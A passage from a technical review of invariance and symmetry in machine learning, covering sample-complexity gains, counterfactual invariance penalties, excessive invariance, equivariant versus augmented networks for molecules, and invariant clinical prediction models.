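| Fitted weights moved 37% of the way to their mean | 0.12 | 0.17 |

The last row enforces the symmetry only partly, and it beats both alternatives when the weights differ. The best choice is 37% when the difference is 0.4, but a developer would not know the difference in advance and would have to tune the percentage on held-out data.

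A false symmetry can still help when data are scarce. With 20 examples, the shared weight has an error of 0.48, compared with 1.11 for ordinary least squares. Ordinary least squares becomes more accurate at 34 examples. A developer who tests a symmetry on a small dataset may therefore see it improve accuracy and wrongly conclude that the symmetry is true.

### How much data a symmetry saves

Tahmasebi and Jegelka (2023), in *The Exact Sample Complexity Gain from Invariances for Kernel Regression*, extend the analysis to a much more flexible family of models that predict by comparing a new input with the training examples. They assume that the target is exactly invariant. For a finite group, invariance then has the same effect as multiplying the number of training examples by the size of the group, so with the four quarter-turns, 1,000 images are as useful as 4,000. A continuous group, such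 as all rotations, can also reduce the number of dimensions in which the model has to learn, which makes the error fall faster as data are added. They prove that no method can improve on these rates by more than a constant factor.

The sensor example gained much less than this. Its group has 3,628,800 members, but 50 examples became only as useful as 491, because the linear model had only ten numbers to learn. Even flexible models may need a lot of data to get the full gain. *On the Sample Complexity of Learning under Invariance and Geometric Stability* (2021) shows that the size of the group determines the largest possible gain, while other properties of its transformations determine how quickly a model approaches that gain as data increases. For the group of all reorderings, the possible gain is enormous, but a model may approach it slowly.

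Averaging over a large group is also impractical. *Achieving Approximate Symmetry Is Exponentially Easier than Exact Symmetry* (2025) proves that averaging guarantees exact invariance only if it covers the whole group, but that the number of transformations needed for approximate invariance grows only with the logarithm of the group's size. Developers often average over a random sample of transformations. Models with the invariance built into their architecture avoid the problem. *Efficient Learning and Symmetry Discovery under Exact Invariances* (2026) presents a way to learn with exact invariances in polynomial time, without summing over the group.

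Adly (2026), in *Measuring the Symmetry-Data Exchange Rate*, tested the predicted saving on an artificial task. Small networks classified points in a ring-shaped region by a petal pattern that repeats up to 12 times around the centre. The theory predicts that doubling the number of repeats doubles the advantage of an invariant network over an ordinary one. The estimated growth was somewhat higher, but the more cautious of two uncertainty intervals included no growth, and a rerun of the experiment was inconclusive.

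Another comparison in the same study gave a clearer result. Adly trained ordinary networks on all the rotated copies of each point. These networks missed the target accuracy when tested on a single copy, but when Adly averaged their outputs over the rotations, they matched the invariant network exactly. On this task, training on rotated data worked as well as building the symmetry into the architecture, as long as the outputs were also averaged at test time.

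### Symmetries that hold only in part

Adly also built a network that averaged over the same number of rotations but at the wrong angles. It needed more data than an unconstrained network, so the gain came from the correct symmetry, not from averaging itself.

Many real symmetries hold for only some inputs. A half-turn leaves a handwritten 0 or 8 readable as the same digit but turns a 6 into a 9. A model that must ignore half-turns gives 6s and 9s the same label, so if they are equally common, it misreads at least half of them. In *A General Theory of Correct, Incorrect, and Extrinsic Equivariance*, Wang, Zhu and colleagues (2023) prove lower bounds on this kind of error for classification and regression. They classify a symmetry at each input as correct if the true answer obeys it, incorrect if it doesn't, and extrinsic if the transformation produces an input that never occurs in the data,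 such as an upside-down passport photograph. They show that extrinsic symmetries can also do harm.

For numerical outputs, if the true answer changes by ε under a transformation and the model's output does not change, the model must be wrong by at least ε/2 on one of the two inputs. *Approximately Equivariant Networks for Imperfectly Symmetric Dynamics* (2022) gives the equivariant version of this bound and proposes models that can depart from the symmetry about as far as the true function does. *Approximation-Generalization Trade-offs under (Approximate) Group Equivariance* (2023) works out when matching the true function's degree of symmetry in this way gives the best performance on new data. The partly shrunken weights in the sensor example are a simple case of this matching.

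### Counterfactual invariance

A developer may want a model's output not to depend on the sentiment of a product review, but no group of transformations changes the sentiment and leaves everything else alone. In *Counterfactual Invariance to Spurious Correlations*, Veitch, D'Amour and colleagues (2021) study counterfactual invariance in such cases. Since nobody observes the same text with two values of the factor that should not matter, they look for consequences of invariance that can be seen in ordinary data. These consequences depend on whether the text causes the label or the label causes the text.

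In their example of a label that causes the text, a model predicts a film's star rating *Y* from a review *X*, and *Z* is the film's genre. The reviewer forms an opinion and then writes the review to express it. An invariant predictor *f* must satisfy *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*, which means that among reviews with the same rating, its outputs have the same distribution in every genre.

When a model predicts how many readers will vote a product review helpful, the text causes the label, because readers vote after reading it. Let *Z* be the sentiment of the review. Sentiment and votes may be correlated through a common cause, such as the type of product, if people who review books are more cheerful than people who review clothes and book buyers vote more readily. An invariant predictor must then satisfy *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, so its outputs have the same distribution for positive and negative reviews overall.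 If the correlation instead comes from how the reviews were selected for the dataset, the condition is again *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*, provided the correlation is *purely spurious*, meaning that given *Z* and the part of the text that *Z* does not affect, the rest of the text adds no information about the label.

Veitch and colleagues turn each condition into a penalty with the *maximum mean discrepancy* (MMD), a distance between two distributions. It compares the average values of a function under the two and takes the largest gap that any function in a chosen family of smooth functions can produce. With a rich enough family, the distance is zero only if the distributions are identical. For a yes-or-no label and factor, the penalties are

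marginal: MMD(*f* when *Z* = 0, *f* when *Z* = 1)

conditional: MMD(*f* when *Z* = 0 and *Y* = 0, *f* when *Z* = 1 and *Y* = 0) + the same for *Y* = 1

The marginal penalty enforces *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z*, and the conditional penalty enforces *f*(*X*) ⊥ *Z* | *Y*. The developer adds the appropriate penalty to the training objective. This requires data from only one environment, but the data must record *Z* or a stand-in for it, such as star ratings when *Z* is sentiment.

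### What goes wrong with the wrong penalty

Suppose a dataset contains equal numbers of romances and horror films, and 70% of the romances but only 30% of the horror films have high ratings. A perfect predictor would output "high" for 70% of romances and 30% of horror films. Its conditional penalty would be zero, but its marginal penalty would be large. To bring the marginal penalty to zero, the model would have to get at least 20% of its predictions wrong.

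It could do so by lowering the score of any review that looks like a romance, which would make its output depend more on genre. Veitch and colleagues found in one of their text experiments that the marginal penalty made a model more sensitive to the factor it should have ignored.

The conditional penalty can be just as unsuitable for helpfulness votes. Suppose a good predictor relies on how well a review is written, which is unrelated to sentiment. Among the reviews that readers voted helpful, many cheerful ones are about books and got their votes easily, so on average they are less well written than the gloomy ones. The conditional penalty would push the model to remove this real difference from its predictions. In a causal graph, writing quality and product type both have arrows into the votes, and conditioning on the votes opens the path between them.

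Kaur, Kıcıman and Sharma (2022), in *Modeling the Data-Generating Process is Necessary for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, prove that no single independence condition is right for every kind of shift. They argue that a developer needs to know only how each irrelevant attribute came to be correlated with the label, not the full causal graph. Data can reveal this in special cases, but usually a person has to supply it. If the environment is correlated with the true causes of the label, as when more women attend one of the hospitals, only conditions that compare cases within the same environment remain valid.

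Behnam and Wang (2026), in *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, try to choose the condition automatically. Their method trains a model under three candidate conditions and gradually puts most weight on the one the model can satisfy while still predicting well. They prove that the method finds the right structure if that structure is among the three and the training environments differ in enough ways. Because the method needs data from more than one environment, a developer with data from a single hospital could not use it.

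### Why the right condition is still not enough

A model could predict "high" for short reviews of romances and long reviews of horror films, and "low" for the rest. If half the reviews in each genre are short at every rating, the model predicts "high" for half of each group and satisfies both conditions. But changing the genre of any review while keeping its length would reverse the prediction. The model can satisfy the conditions without being counterfactually invariant because they apply only to whole groups, not to each individual text.

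Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their conditions are necessary but not sufficient. Fawkes and Evans (2023), in *Results on Counterfactual Invariance*, prove that for a yes-or-no prediction, no set of independence conditions limits how often a change in *Z* would alter the output. In their simplest example, the same data are compatible with infinitely many causal models, and exactly one of them is invariant.

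They also prove that for almost all causal models with discrete variables, a predictor is counterfactually invariant only if it uses nothing that *Z* affects. If *Z* affects every input, the only invariant predictor gives everyone the same answer. This matters for fairness, where *Z* might be a person's sex or race, which many researchers argue influences nearly everything in the record. The theorem concerns exact invariance, but a developer may accept a model whose output rarely changes. A penalty may achieve this, but a low penalty does not establish it, so the developer has to check the model on altered inputs.

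### The guarantee under shift

Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor with the lowest training error is also the best invariant predictor in the new environment. The theorem covers environments that share a causal graph, have the same proportion of each label, and differ only in the common causes that link *Z* to the label or in how the data were selected. A model trained on a website where most reviews are about books could thus be used on one where few are.

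The theorem needs no further assumptions if the label causes the text. If the text causes the label, the correlation must be purely spurious and come from either a common cause or selection, but not both. If it comes from a common cause, the effect of that cause on the label must also simply add to the effect of the text. Otherwise, the same text could have a different relation to the label in each environment.

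The invariant predictor may not be the best predictor in the worst case. For example, enthusiastic reviewers may write longer, more detailed reviews, which readers find more helpful. This detail is useful in every environment, but an invariant predictor has to ignore it because it is affected by sentiment. Veitch and colleagues prove that the invariant predictor is also the best worst-case predictor if such shared features carry no extra information, the correlation is purely spurious, and no value of *Z* completely determines the label.

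### Models that are too invariant

A model that always gives the same output satisfies every invariance. Less extreme forms of excessive invariance can also leave a model's output unchanged when the correct answer changes. *Excessive Invariance Causes Adversarial Vulnerability* (Jacobsen, Behrmann and colleagues, 2018) found this in ordinary image classifiers. The researchers built a network that can run backwards, from its internal values to an image. They combined the values that determine the classification of one image with the remaining values from another, then ran the network backwards. Each resulting image looked like the second image, but the network assigned it exactly the same probabilities for all 1,000 classes as the first. A similar attack worked on a standard network.

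These networks ignore parts of their input although no one designed them to. Jacobsen and colleagues attribute this partly to the usual training objective, which rewards a network for finding enough evidence to predict the label but not for using the rest. Their remedy trains another classifier to predict the label from the unused values, and trains the main network to keep information about the label out of those values.

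Tramèr, Behrmann and colleagues (2020), in *Fundamental Tradeoffs between Invariance and Sensitivity to Adversarial Perturbations*, argue that asking for invariance can make the problem worse. Developers often train image classifiers to keep the same output under any sufficiently small change to the pixels, but such a change can turn one digit into another. Tramèr and colleagues examined a digit classifier that was mathematically guaranteed, for 87% of test images, to answer correctly and to keep that answer if every pixel changed by up to 0.4 on a scale from 0 to 1. They altered digits within this limit and asked people to read them. The classifier agreed with the human majority on 63% of 100 automatically altered digits and on only 12% of 50 that a researcher had altered by hand. The guarantee was mathematically correct, but it kept the classifier's answer the same even when the alteration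 had changed which digit the image showed.

A smaller limit does not fully solve the problem, because even classifiers trained against changes below 0.1 were more vulnerable to such images than an ordinary network. A better measure of distance is also hard to construct. Tramèr and colleagues prove that constructing one that always places images of the same digit closer together than images of different digits is as hard as recognising the digits.

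Other work suggests that the trade-off is less rigid than this. In *On the Effect of Adversarial Training Against Invariance-based Adversarial Examples*, Rauter, Nocker and colleagues (2023) trained a digit classifier on both images with irrelevant changes and images with meaningful ones. They used human labels because the earlier algorithm's were unreliable. The classifier was right on 79% of images with irrelevant changes and 71% of images with meaningful ones. An ordinary classifier scored 0% and 80%, and one trained only to ignore irrelevant changes scored 88.9% and 57.9%. Training on both kinds of image was a better compromise, though it did not remove the trade-off. Each test used only 100 images.

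Dong and Qin (2026), in *Evaluating invariance training with certified answer-changing controls in neural graph algorithms*, avoid the need for human labels. Their networks find the cheapest set of roads that connects all the towns on a map. Connecting a new cluster of towns by a single road can never change which of the original roads belong to this set, but connecting it by two roads can. Training the networks to ignore single-road additions cut the share of maps on which such an addition wrongly changed their answer from 2.91% to between 0.52% and 2.02%. But their response rate to two-road additions that did change the correct answer also fell, from 97.6% to between 66.0% and 79.0%.

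The networks became less responsive only to meaningful changes that resembled the ones they had learned to ignore. Ordinary testing would have missed this because accuracy on unaltered maps of the same size barely changed. A test that changed the cost of an existing road would also have missed it, because the networks still responded to such changes about 99.5% of the time.

This loss was avoidable on this task. Dong and Qin took a network without invariance training, split each map wherever only a single road or town connected two parts, and ran the network on each part separately. This removed every violation they had observed and preserved both accuracy and the network's responses to meaningful changes. They could do this because they knew exactly which parts of a map could affect each answer. Developers working with reviews or medical images rarely know this about their inputs.

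## Experiments in physics and chemistry: symmetry built in or learned

In physics and chemistry, developers often know a symmetry exactly. For example, a molecule's energy is invariant to rotation, and the force on each atom is equivariant. Developers can build the symmetry into a network's architecture or train an ordinary network to learn it from rotated examples. Which approach is better remains an open question. The proof that averaging over a true symmetry cannot raise a model's expected error does not settle it, because the proof does not account for computing time or the difficulty of training a constrained network.

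### What each method involves

An equivariant network is a stack of layers that each obey the symmetry. For a layer that multiplies its input by a matrix of weights *W*, Pertigkiozoglou, Petrache and colleagues (2026), in *Recurrent Equivariant Constraint Modulation*, write the requirement as

*W* ρ<sub>in</sub>(*g*) = ρ<sub>out</sub>(*g*) *W* for every transformation *g* in the group,

where ρ<sub>in</sub>(*g*) and ρ<sub>out</sub>(*g*) are the matrices that apply *g* to the layer's input and output. This is the definition of equivariance applied to a single layer.

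Suppose the input and the output are each a single arrow in three-dimensional space, such as a velocity. An ordinary layer has a 3 × 3 matrix with nine free weights. Only multiples of the identity matrix satisfy the condition for every rotation, so an equivariant layer has one free weight and can only stretch, shrink or reverse the arrow. If the output is a single number, such as an energy, the matrix must be zero, since any other would favour some direction. The network therefore has to compute energy from quantities that rotation doesn't change, such as lengths and angles.

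Many networks also use features that describe finer variation with direction. A feature of *angular order* ℓ consists of 2ℓ + 1 numbers, so a plain number has order 0 and an arrow has order 1. Equivariant networks combine these features with *tensor products*, which multiply two features in a way that preserves the symmetry. *Unconstrained learning of equivariant atomistic properties* (Abbott, Pegolo and colleagues, 2026) reports that the computation required by the simplest method grows with the sixth power of the highest order, so going from order 2 to order 4 takes 64 times as much computation. For more efficient methods, computation grows with the third power, so the same increase in order takes eight times as much.

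The alternative is *data augmentation*. Whenever a molecule comes up in training, the program rotates it at random, rotates the correct forces to match, and leaves the correct energy unchanged. The network keeps all its weights and uses fast standard operations, but it obeys the symmetry only approximately.

### The same advantage at every compute budget

*Does Equivariance Matter at Scale?* (Brehmer, Behrends and colleagues, 2024) compared built-in and learned symmetry on 400,000 simulated scenes of colliding rigid objects, with three to ten objects in each. A network received the objects' positions at two moments and had to predict them at a third.

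The physics is equivariant to rotations, reflections and shifts only if the direction of gravity rotates with the scene, so the input has to include gravity. A developer who left it out would impose a false symmetry, under which a block should fall sideways as readily as down.

Both networks were transformers, the architecture behind current language models, but only the equivariant one had the spatial symmetry built in. Brehmer and colleagues trained them with budgets from 10<sup>16</sup> to 10<sup>19</sup> arithmetic operations and tried several ways of dividing each budget between network size and training length. The equivariant network's error was about half the ordinary network's at every budget. According to the curve they fitted to the ordinary network's results, it would need about 13 times as much compute to halve its error.

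That saving is partly theoretical, because Brehmer and colleagues counted operations instead of measuring time. Two of their models with the same count could differ tenfold in training time. The equivariant software also used the hardware less efficiently, so slow software could cancel most of the saving.

They also fixed the compute budget and varied the number of distinct training examples. When examples were scarce, the equivariant network did far better than an ordinary one trained without augmentation. Augmentation closed this gap when the ordinary network passed through the data thousands of times, with new transformations on each pass. But when data were so plentiful that the ordinary network saw each example only once, augmentation made no difference. The equivariant network stayed ahead at the same compute budget, so augmentation made up for a shortage of data but not of compute.

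### An advantage that grows with compute

Ngo and Ravanbakhsh (2025), in *Scaling Laws and Symmetry, Evidence from Neural Force Fields*, found a larger benefit. A *neural force field* predicts a molecule's energy and the forces on its atoms, replacing a slow quantum-mechanical calculation. They trained four kinds of network on up to 34 million molecular structures, showing each structure once, and fitted the lowest error at each compute budget *C* to a power law:

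error = *F* × *C*<sup>−γ</sup>

The constant *F* sets the starting level, and the exponent γ determines how quickly the error falls as compute grows. The last two columns below follow from the fitted exponents.

| Network | Geometry it uses | γ | Error left after a tenfold increase in compute | Compute needed to halve the error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unconstrained | Arrows between atoms, with no symmetry rule | 0.142 | 72% | 132 times |
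| EGNN | Equivariant arrows | 0.173 | 67% | 55 times |
| GemNet-OC | Distances and angles among up to four atoms | 0.255 | 56% | 15 times |
| eSEN | Equivariant features of order 2 or higher | 0.403 | 40% | 5.6 times |

A network with a larger exponent can be less accurate at low compute but more accurate at high compute. On the fitted curves, GemNet-OC is more accurate than eSEN below about 1.2 × 10<sup>16</sup> operations and less accurate above that. Each tenfold increase in compute multiplies the ratio of the unconstrained network's error to eSEN's by 1.8. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh repeated the analysis measuring compute in hours of processor time, which penalizes equivariant operations for being slow, and high-order networks still improved fastest.

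Augmentation did not change the unconstrained network's exponent. When Ngo and Ravanbakhsh trained the network for 100 passes on 1% of the data, it overfitted and its error stopped following the power law. Training on rotated copies restored the original exponent of about 0.14 but did not raise it. Adding a penalty for errors on five rotated copies of each molecule also left the exponent unchanged, and training took six times as much compute.

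It is less clear that symmetry itself caused the differences between the four networks. GemNet-OC uses only distances and angles, yet it improved faster than EGNN, perhaps because it processes four atoms at a time. Raising the highest order in eSEN from 2 to 4 increased its exponent, but both versions are fully equivariant, so the gain came from finer geometry rather than symmetry. Theory does not explain the pattern either. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh point out that symmetry reduces the number of dimensions too little, since rotations account for only three of the roughly 3*n* dimensions of a molecule with *n* atoms.

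### Networks that learn the symmetry

Some prominent systems have moved away from built-in symmetry. AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's program for predicting protein structures, had equivariance in its architecture. AlphaFold 3 dropped it and relied on augmentation, as Santos-Escriche, Lin and colleagues (2026) note in *How Do Transformers Learn to Represent Symmetries?* According to Brehmer and colleagues, its developers found that an equivariant architecture offered no benefit. AlphaFold 3's success does not show how much this choice mattered, because the two versions also differ in other ways.

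The Point-Edge Transformer (PET), a network for atoms and molecules, learns rotational symmetry from randomly rotated examples. Domina, Abbott and colleagues (2026), in *How unconstrained machine-learning models learn physical symmetries*, measured how well it does so by rotating a structure into many orientations, rotating each prediction back, and calculating the standard deviation of the results. A perfectly equivariant model would have a standard deviation of zero.

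They compared this symmetry error with the model's prediction error on the same structures. The median ratio was 10% for energy, 31% for forces and 26% for stress, which describes the internal forces in a material. The symmetry error and the rest of the prediction error add as squares, so at a ratio of 31%, perfect symmetry would reduce the force error by only about 5%.

Abbott and colleagues extended the test to other properties. A small PET model was faster and more accurate than the equivariant model MACE-MDP at predicting how charge is distributed in a molecule and how that distribution responds to an electric field. For electron density, the largest PET model needed extra training with a better-suited objective to match the equivariant NequIP-L, but it could process 14 times as many atoms at once on the same hardware.

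They also found a case in which an equivariant network failed because its developers had limited its angular order to save compute. They trained models on one arrangement of 64 gold atoms and tested them on 99 others. The target included components up to order 6. An equivariant model with a lower limit could not fit some of these components, and on others it often did no better than predicting zero when tested on new arrangements. A model with a high enough limit succeeded, as did PET models of similar size, which were faster. The symmetry was true in every case, but the lower limit also excluded correct answers.

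Equivariant networks may also be harder to train, so Pertigkiozoglou and colleagues add unconstrained terms to each equivariant layer and learn the terms' weights during training. They prove, under assumptions about how training converges, that these weights fall to zero if the layer's data are fully symmetric. In a test on recognising three-dimensional objects in random orientations, the added terms raised an equivariant network's accuracy from 68% to 80%. When all the objects were aligned, so that orientation carried information, accuracy rose from 68% to 90%.

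Results for Zatom-1, a transformer that generates molecules and predicts their properties, favour learned symmetry on one task and built-in symmetry on another. Morehead, Cretu and colleagues (2026, *ZATOM-1*) trained the model on rotated copies of its training data. They also tried an equivariant version, PLATOM-1, but made the unconstrained model their main one. Of the drug-sized molecules Zatom-1 generated, 94.1% passed a set of physical plausibility checks, compared with 87.5% for SemlaFlow, the better of two equivariant generators in the comparison.

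Zatom-1 predicted properties much less accurately than the best equivariant networks. Its mean error for an electron energy level was 0.034 electronvolts, compared with 0.014 for EquiformerV2, and its error for the dipole moment, which measures the separation of charge, was nine times as large. The comparison favored EquiformerV2, which researchers had trained and tuned separately for each property, while Zatom-1 predicted them all with one network. Still, the gap is evidence against treating built-in symmetry as obsolete.

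### What rotated examples did not teach

Domina and colleagues gave PET a deliberately difficult target, the order-8 component of a molecule's electron density. After 2,000 passes through the data, its prediction error had not improved. Its symmetry error had fallen, but only because the network had learned to output values close to zero, and zero stays the same under rotation. A developer who monitored only the symmetry error would have thought that training was going well.

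Domina and colleagues repaired the failure with a small change to PET's inputs. PET normally receives the distance and direction from each atom to its neighbours, which correspond to orders 0 and 1. The new inputs described the same geometry but included higher orders. Going up to order 2 did not help, but going up to order 4 or 8 did. The rest of the network remained unconstrained. Abbott and colleagues later found that the change made little difference when the target included components of every order from 0 upwards, so the problem seems to arise mainly when a network must learn a high-order component in isolation.

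PET was also slow to learn an artificial quantity that changes sign when a molecule is replaced by its mirror image. Its error did not improve for about 120 passes, then fell steeply. Calculating this quantity requires combining at least three vectors, and at first the network had almost no internal features that did so.

Santos-Escriche and colleagues tested which symmetries small transformers learn easily, using sets of points that outline three-dimensional objects. In one task, the label depended on properties such as the number of holes in the object, which do not change when the object is rotated, stretched or sheared. The transformers needed only a few altered copies of each object to learn to ignore rotations, reflections, shifts and changes of size. They needed many more for stretching and shearing, which change angles, and even then they were less accurate. On a second dataset, of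 everyday objects, combinations such as a rotation with a shift were harder to learn than either alone.

The design of a transformer helps to explain this. A transformer calculates how much one point influences another from a weighted sum of products of their coordinates. With suitable weights, this sum does not change when both points rotate together. The trained transformers appeared to handle shifts by subtracting one point's position from the others. These solutions also worked for larger shifts and changes of size than those in training. Success with rotated molecules is therefore weak evidence that augmentation will teach some other invariance equally well.

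### Why the studies disagree

Brehmer and colleagues found a constant advantage for equivariance and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh found a growing one, while Abbott and colleagues often found none. Much of this difference may come from which non-equivariant network each study used for comparison. Brehmer and colleagues compared two transformers with similar designs. Ngo and Ravanbakhsh could not train standard transformers stably, so they used a basic network that passes information between neighbouring atoms, and it became less accurate as they added layers. Its low exponent may be due as much to that design as to the missing symmetry. Comparing PET with eSEN over a wide range of training budgets would help separate the two explanations, but none of these studies did so.

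The amount of repetition matters too. Domina and colleagues trained PET for 2,000 passes with fresh rotations, close to the conditions under which augmentation caught up in the rigid-body experiment. But repetition can't be the whole explanation, because in the force-field study eSEN's lead over the augmented network kept growing during 100 passes.

The teams also measured different computing requirements. Brehmer and colleagues counted training operations, and Ngo and Ravanbakhsh also measured training time. Abbott and colleagues measured the time and memory that a finished model needs for each prediction, which may matter more to someone who plans to run it millions of times. Their comparisons used models that other groups had trained in different ways and released. They ran MACE-MDP without available software that speeds it up, and part of PET's eventual lead over NequIP-L came from better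 training targets.

PET learned energy (order 0) and force (order 1) well. Electron density also includes higher orders, and for these, symmetry error made up a larger share of PET's total error.

### When approximate symmetry is not enough

A molecular simulation predicts the forces on the atoms, moves them a tiny distance and repeats this many times. If the predicted energy depends slightly on orientation, an isolated molecule can begin to spin even though nothing has pushed it. An error too small to notice in one prediction could build up over a long run. Domina and colleagues cite earlier work in which PET nonetheless gave stable simulations of condensed matter, such as liquids and solids. But a low average error on single structures does not establish that long runs will be stable, so a developer has to test them directly.

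Approximate symmetry can also become the main limitation as a model improves. In the electron-density models of Abbott and colleagues, the symmetry error for orders 3 and 4 was at least half as large as the error that remained after averaging over orientations, and making the network bigger reduced both at about the same rate. Dipole moments calculated from the most accurate densities varied with orientation by about half the model's error.

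A developer can reduce the symmetry error without changing the architecture by averaging over orientations or by averaging the predictions of several independently trained networks. Abbott and colleagues found that the symmetry error was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the number of networks, so eight networks have about 35% of the error of one.

Averaging over orientations does not correct a prediction that is wrong in every orientation. For one fluorine-containing molecule, the agreement between the predicted and reference spectra ranged from 0.80 to 0.99 depending on orientation, where 1 is a perfect match, and the average over all orientations was no closer to the reference. Abbott and colleagues attribute most such failures to kinds of chemistry that were rare in the training data. The poorly predicted spectra depended on orientation more than ten times as strongly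 as the well-predicted ones. A user without a reference spectrum can therefore rotate a new molecule and treat a large change in the prediction as a warning.

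## Experiments on clinical, tabular, image and text predictors

Hospital records and product reviews rarely have a symmetry as exact as the rotation of a molecule, so developers have to choose the invariance using a causal graph, a doctor's judgement or a comparison of several datasets. Any of these can be wrong, so an experiment on such a predictor tests the specification as well as the training method. Some researchers report the error in the worst environment or group, which most of the theory addresses, while others report average accuracy, on which an invariant model often scores lower than one trained without the constraint.

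### The surgery estimator on simulated patients and rented bikes

Subbaswamy and colleagues first tested the surgery estimator on data simulated from their lung-cancer graph with linear relationships. They trained on ten environments that differed in how strongly smoking influenced aspirin use, then tested over a wider range of that influence. Ordinary least squares had the lowest error near the training conditions, but its error grew quickly outside them, while the surgery estimator's error stayed almost constant. A feature-selection method was also stable but less accurate, because on this graph it could only predict the average for everyone.

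In a second simulation, the influence of smoking on cancer varied. The training average was then no longer a safe prediction, and the error of feature selection also grew quickly, while surgery remained stable. Both results confirm the theory under ideal conditions, since the estimator was given the same graph that generated the data.

The real-data test used 17,379 hourly records from a bike-rental scheme. The task was to predict the square root of the number of rentals from temperature, how warm it felt, humidity and wind speed. Subbaswamy and colleagues treated each season of each year as an environment, trained on three seasons of a year and tested on the fourth. In their graph, they assumed that the mechanisms behind temperature, humidity and wind change with the season. They compared surgery with feature selection and with *anchor regression*, which protects only against shifts up to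 a size that the developer chooses. The table gives mean squared errors.

| Test data | Least squares | Anchor regression | Feature selection | Surgery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1, season 1 | 20.8 | 20.5 | 42.2 | 20.7 |
| Year 1, season 2 | 23.2 | 23.2 | 29.9 | 23.8 |
| Year 1, season 3 | 32.2 | 31.4 | 32.2 | 29.9 |
| Year 1, season 4 | 29.2 | 29.1 | 29.1 | 28.2 |
| Year 2, season 1 | 32.5 | 32.2 | 32.6 | 36.1 |
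| Year 2, season 2 | 39.3 | 39.2 | 46.1 | 39.5 |
| Year 2, season 3 | 47.7 | 46.7 | 48.2 | 54.8 |
| Year 2, season 4 | 46.2 | 46.0 | 46.1 | 44.4 |

Surgery had the lowest error in three of the eight tests and the highest in two. Subbaswamy and colleagues observe that it tended to perform best in seasons 3 and 4, where least squares did badly, and they attribute this to its stability. Three of those four tests fit this explanation. In the fourth, season 3 of year 2, least squares had its largest error (47.7), but surgery's was even larger (54.8).

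Averaged over this dataset's eight tests, the error was 34.7 for surgery, 33.9 for least squares and 33.5 for anchor regression. Surgery also had the highest worst-test error of any method. This may be because the shifts between seasons were mild enough for limited protection to suffice, or because the graph was wrong, as two of its three authors later suspected.

Surgery did better on Liu and colleagues' Alzheimer's data. Its largest squared error in the unseen age groups was 1.07, compared with 1.14 for anchor regression and 1.40 for an ordinary model with all the features. This is limited evidence about worst-case error on real patients. The age groups contained between 27 and 240 people, and Liu and colleagues tried only three ways of dividing the groups between training and testing, so the gap between 1.07 and 1.14 means little.

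### Learning part of the graph from several hospitals

*I-SPEC*, which learns part of the causal graph from data, still leaves the choice of invariance to a person. Its procedure has three steps.

1. Pool the data from several environments and add a variable that records where each case came from. An existing algorithm then tests which variables are independent of each other once others are known. It draws a *partial ancestral graph*, which leaves the end of an arrow undecided wherever the data can't settle it.
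2. Look at the variables that the environment may affect directly. Their mechanisms may have changed between the datasets, and the developer decides which of these changes the model should withstand.
3. Search the possible sets of features for a surgery-style formula that is stable in every full graph compatible with the partial one. Keep the formula that predicts best on held-out data.

Subbaswamy and Saria tested this approach on 24,787 intensive-care patients from three hospitals, predicting death from 17 features recorded in the first 24 hours. They created the main shift by adding a variable for the time of day of laboratory tests. Morning tests were associated with death at Hospital 1, timing was unrelated to death at Hospital 2, and night tests were associated with death at Hospital 3.

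In the learned graph, 12 variables had mechanisms that might differ between the hospitals. Subbaswamy and Saria chose to protect against changes in only two, the type of admission and the time of the tests. They reasoned that a shift in a variable such as bicarbonate might reflect a real difference in treatment, which ought to affect the prediction.

The researchers trained a logistic regression model at Hospital 1 and measured its AUC at all three hospitals. The AUC depends only on how a model ranks patients, so halving every patient's predicted risk would make the probabilities badly wrong without changing the AUC.

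| Model trained at Hospital 1 | Hospital 1 | Hospital 2 | Hospital 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Uses all features | 0.88 | 0.86 | 0.80 |
| Protected against all 12 possible changes | 0.69 | 0.73 | 0.72 |
| Protected against the two chosen changes | 0.83 | 0.87 | 0.82 |

At its worst hospital, the model with two protections had an AUC of 0.82, compared with 0.80 for the ordinary model. On a simple average of the three hospitals it was slightly behind, at 0.84 against 0.85. The choice of what not to protect against made a much larger difference, as the model with two protections beat the one with more by about 0.10 or more at every hospital.

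The protected models also ranked patients more consistently when trained at different hospitals. Subbaswamy and Saria trained each kind of model at two hospitals and compared how the two versions ranked the same patients. The median correlation was 0.82 for the ordinary model, 0.86 with two protections and 0.90 with all 12. For the ordinary model, the correlation sometimes fell as low as 0.34.

The experiment was easier than real deployment in one respect. Subbaswamy and Saria learned the graph from the pooled data of all three hospitals, so the specification already reflected the shift used in the evaluation. A developer with records from Hospital 1 alone would have had to guess that the timing of tests varies between hospitals. The procedure can still be used in this case, but the list of changeable mechanisms must then come entirely from prior knowledge.

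### Rules that doctors supplied for prostate cancer

*On Aligning Prediction Models with Clinical Experiential Learning* (Vallon, Overman and colleagues, 2025) tested shape constraints from doctors on the records of 85,432 American men who were diagnosed with prostate cancer in 2004 or 2005 and then had surgery or radiotherapy. The models used 23 features to predict whether a patient would be alive ten years after treatment. About 75% of the patients survived that long.

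Vallon and colleagues asked five clinicians how a rise in each feature would affect survival if everything else stayed the same. They kept the features on which most clinicians agreed and discussed these with their main clinical collaborator. They ended up with nine features that should never raise predicted survival as they increase: age, a score for other illnesses, four measures of the cancer's stage, the blood level of prostate-specific antigen (PSA), and two grades of how abnormal the cancer cells look.

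The models were sums of many small decision trees, built with software that can enforce such constraints during training. Without the constraints, a model trained on 68,345 patients sometimes predicted higher average survival as the tumour's stage or the PSA level rose, even in ranges with plenty of patients. With the constraints, average predicted survival only fell or stayed flat as either rose. Both models had an AUC of 0.77 on the 17,087 patients held back for testing.

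To test whether the amount of data mattered, Vallon and colleagues repeated the comparison at 18 smaller training set sizes, from 100 to 8,000 patients, drawing 300 random samples of each size. The constraints improved the AUC only at sizes 100 and 200. Above that, constrained and unconstrained models scored the same but still gave individual patients different predictions. When the researchers reversed the nine constraints, so that predicted survival had to rise with age and stage, the models did significantly worse at every size. Constraints can therefore harm performance, and the clinicians' rules avoided this because they agreed with the data.

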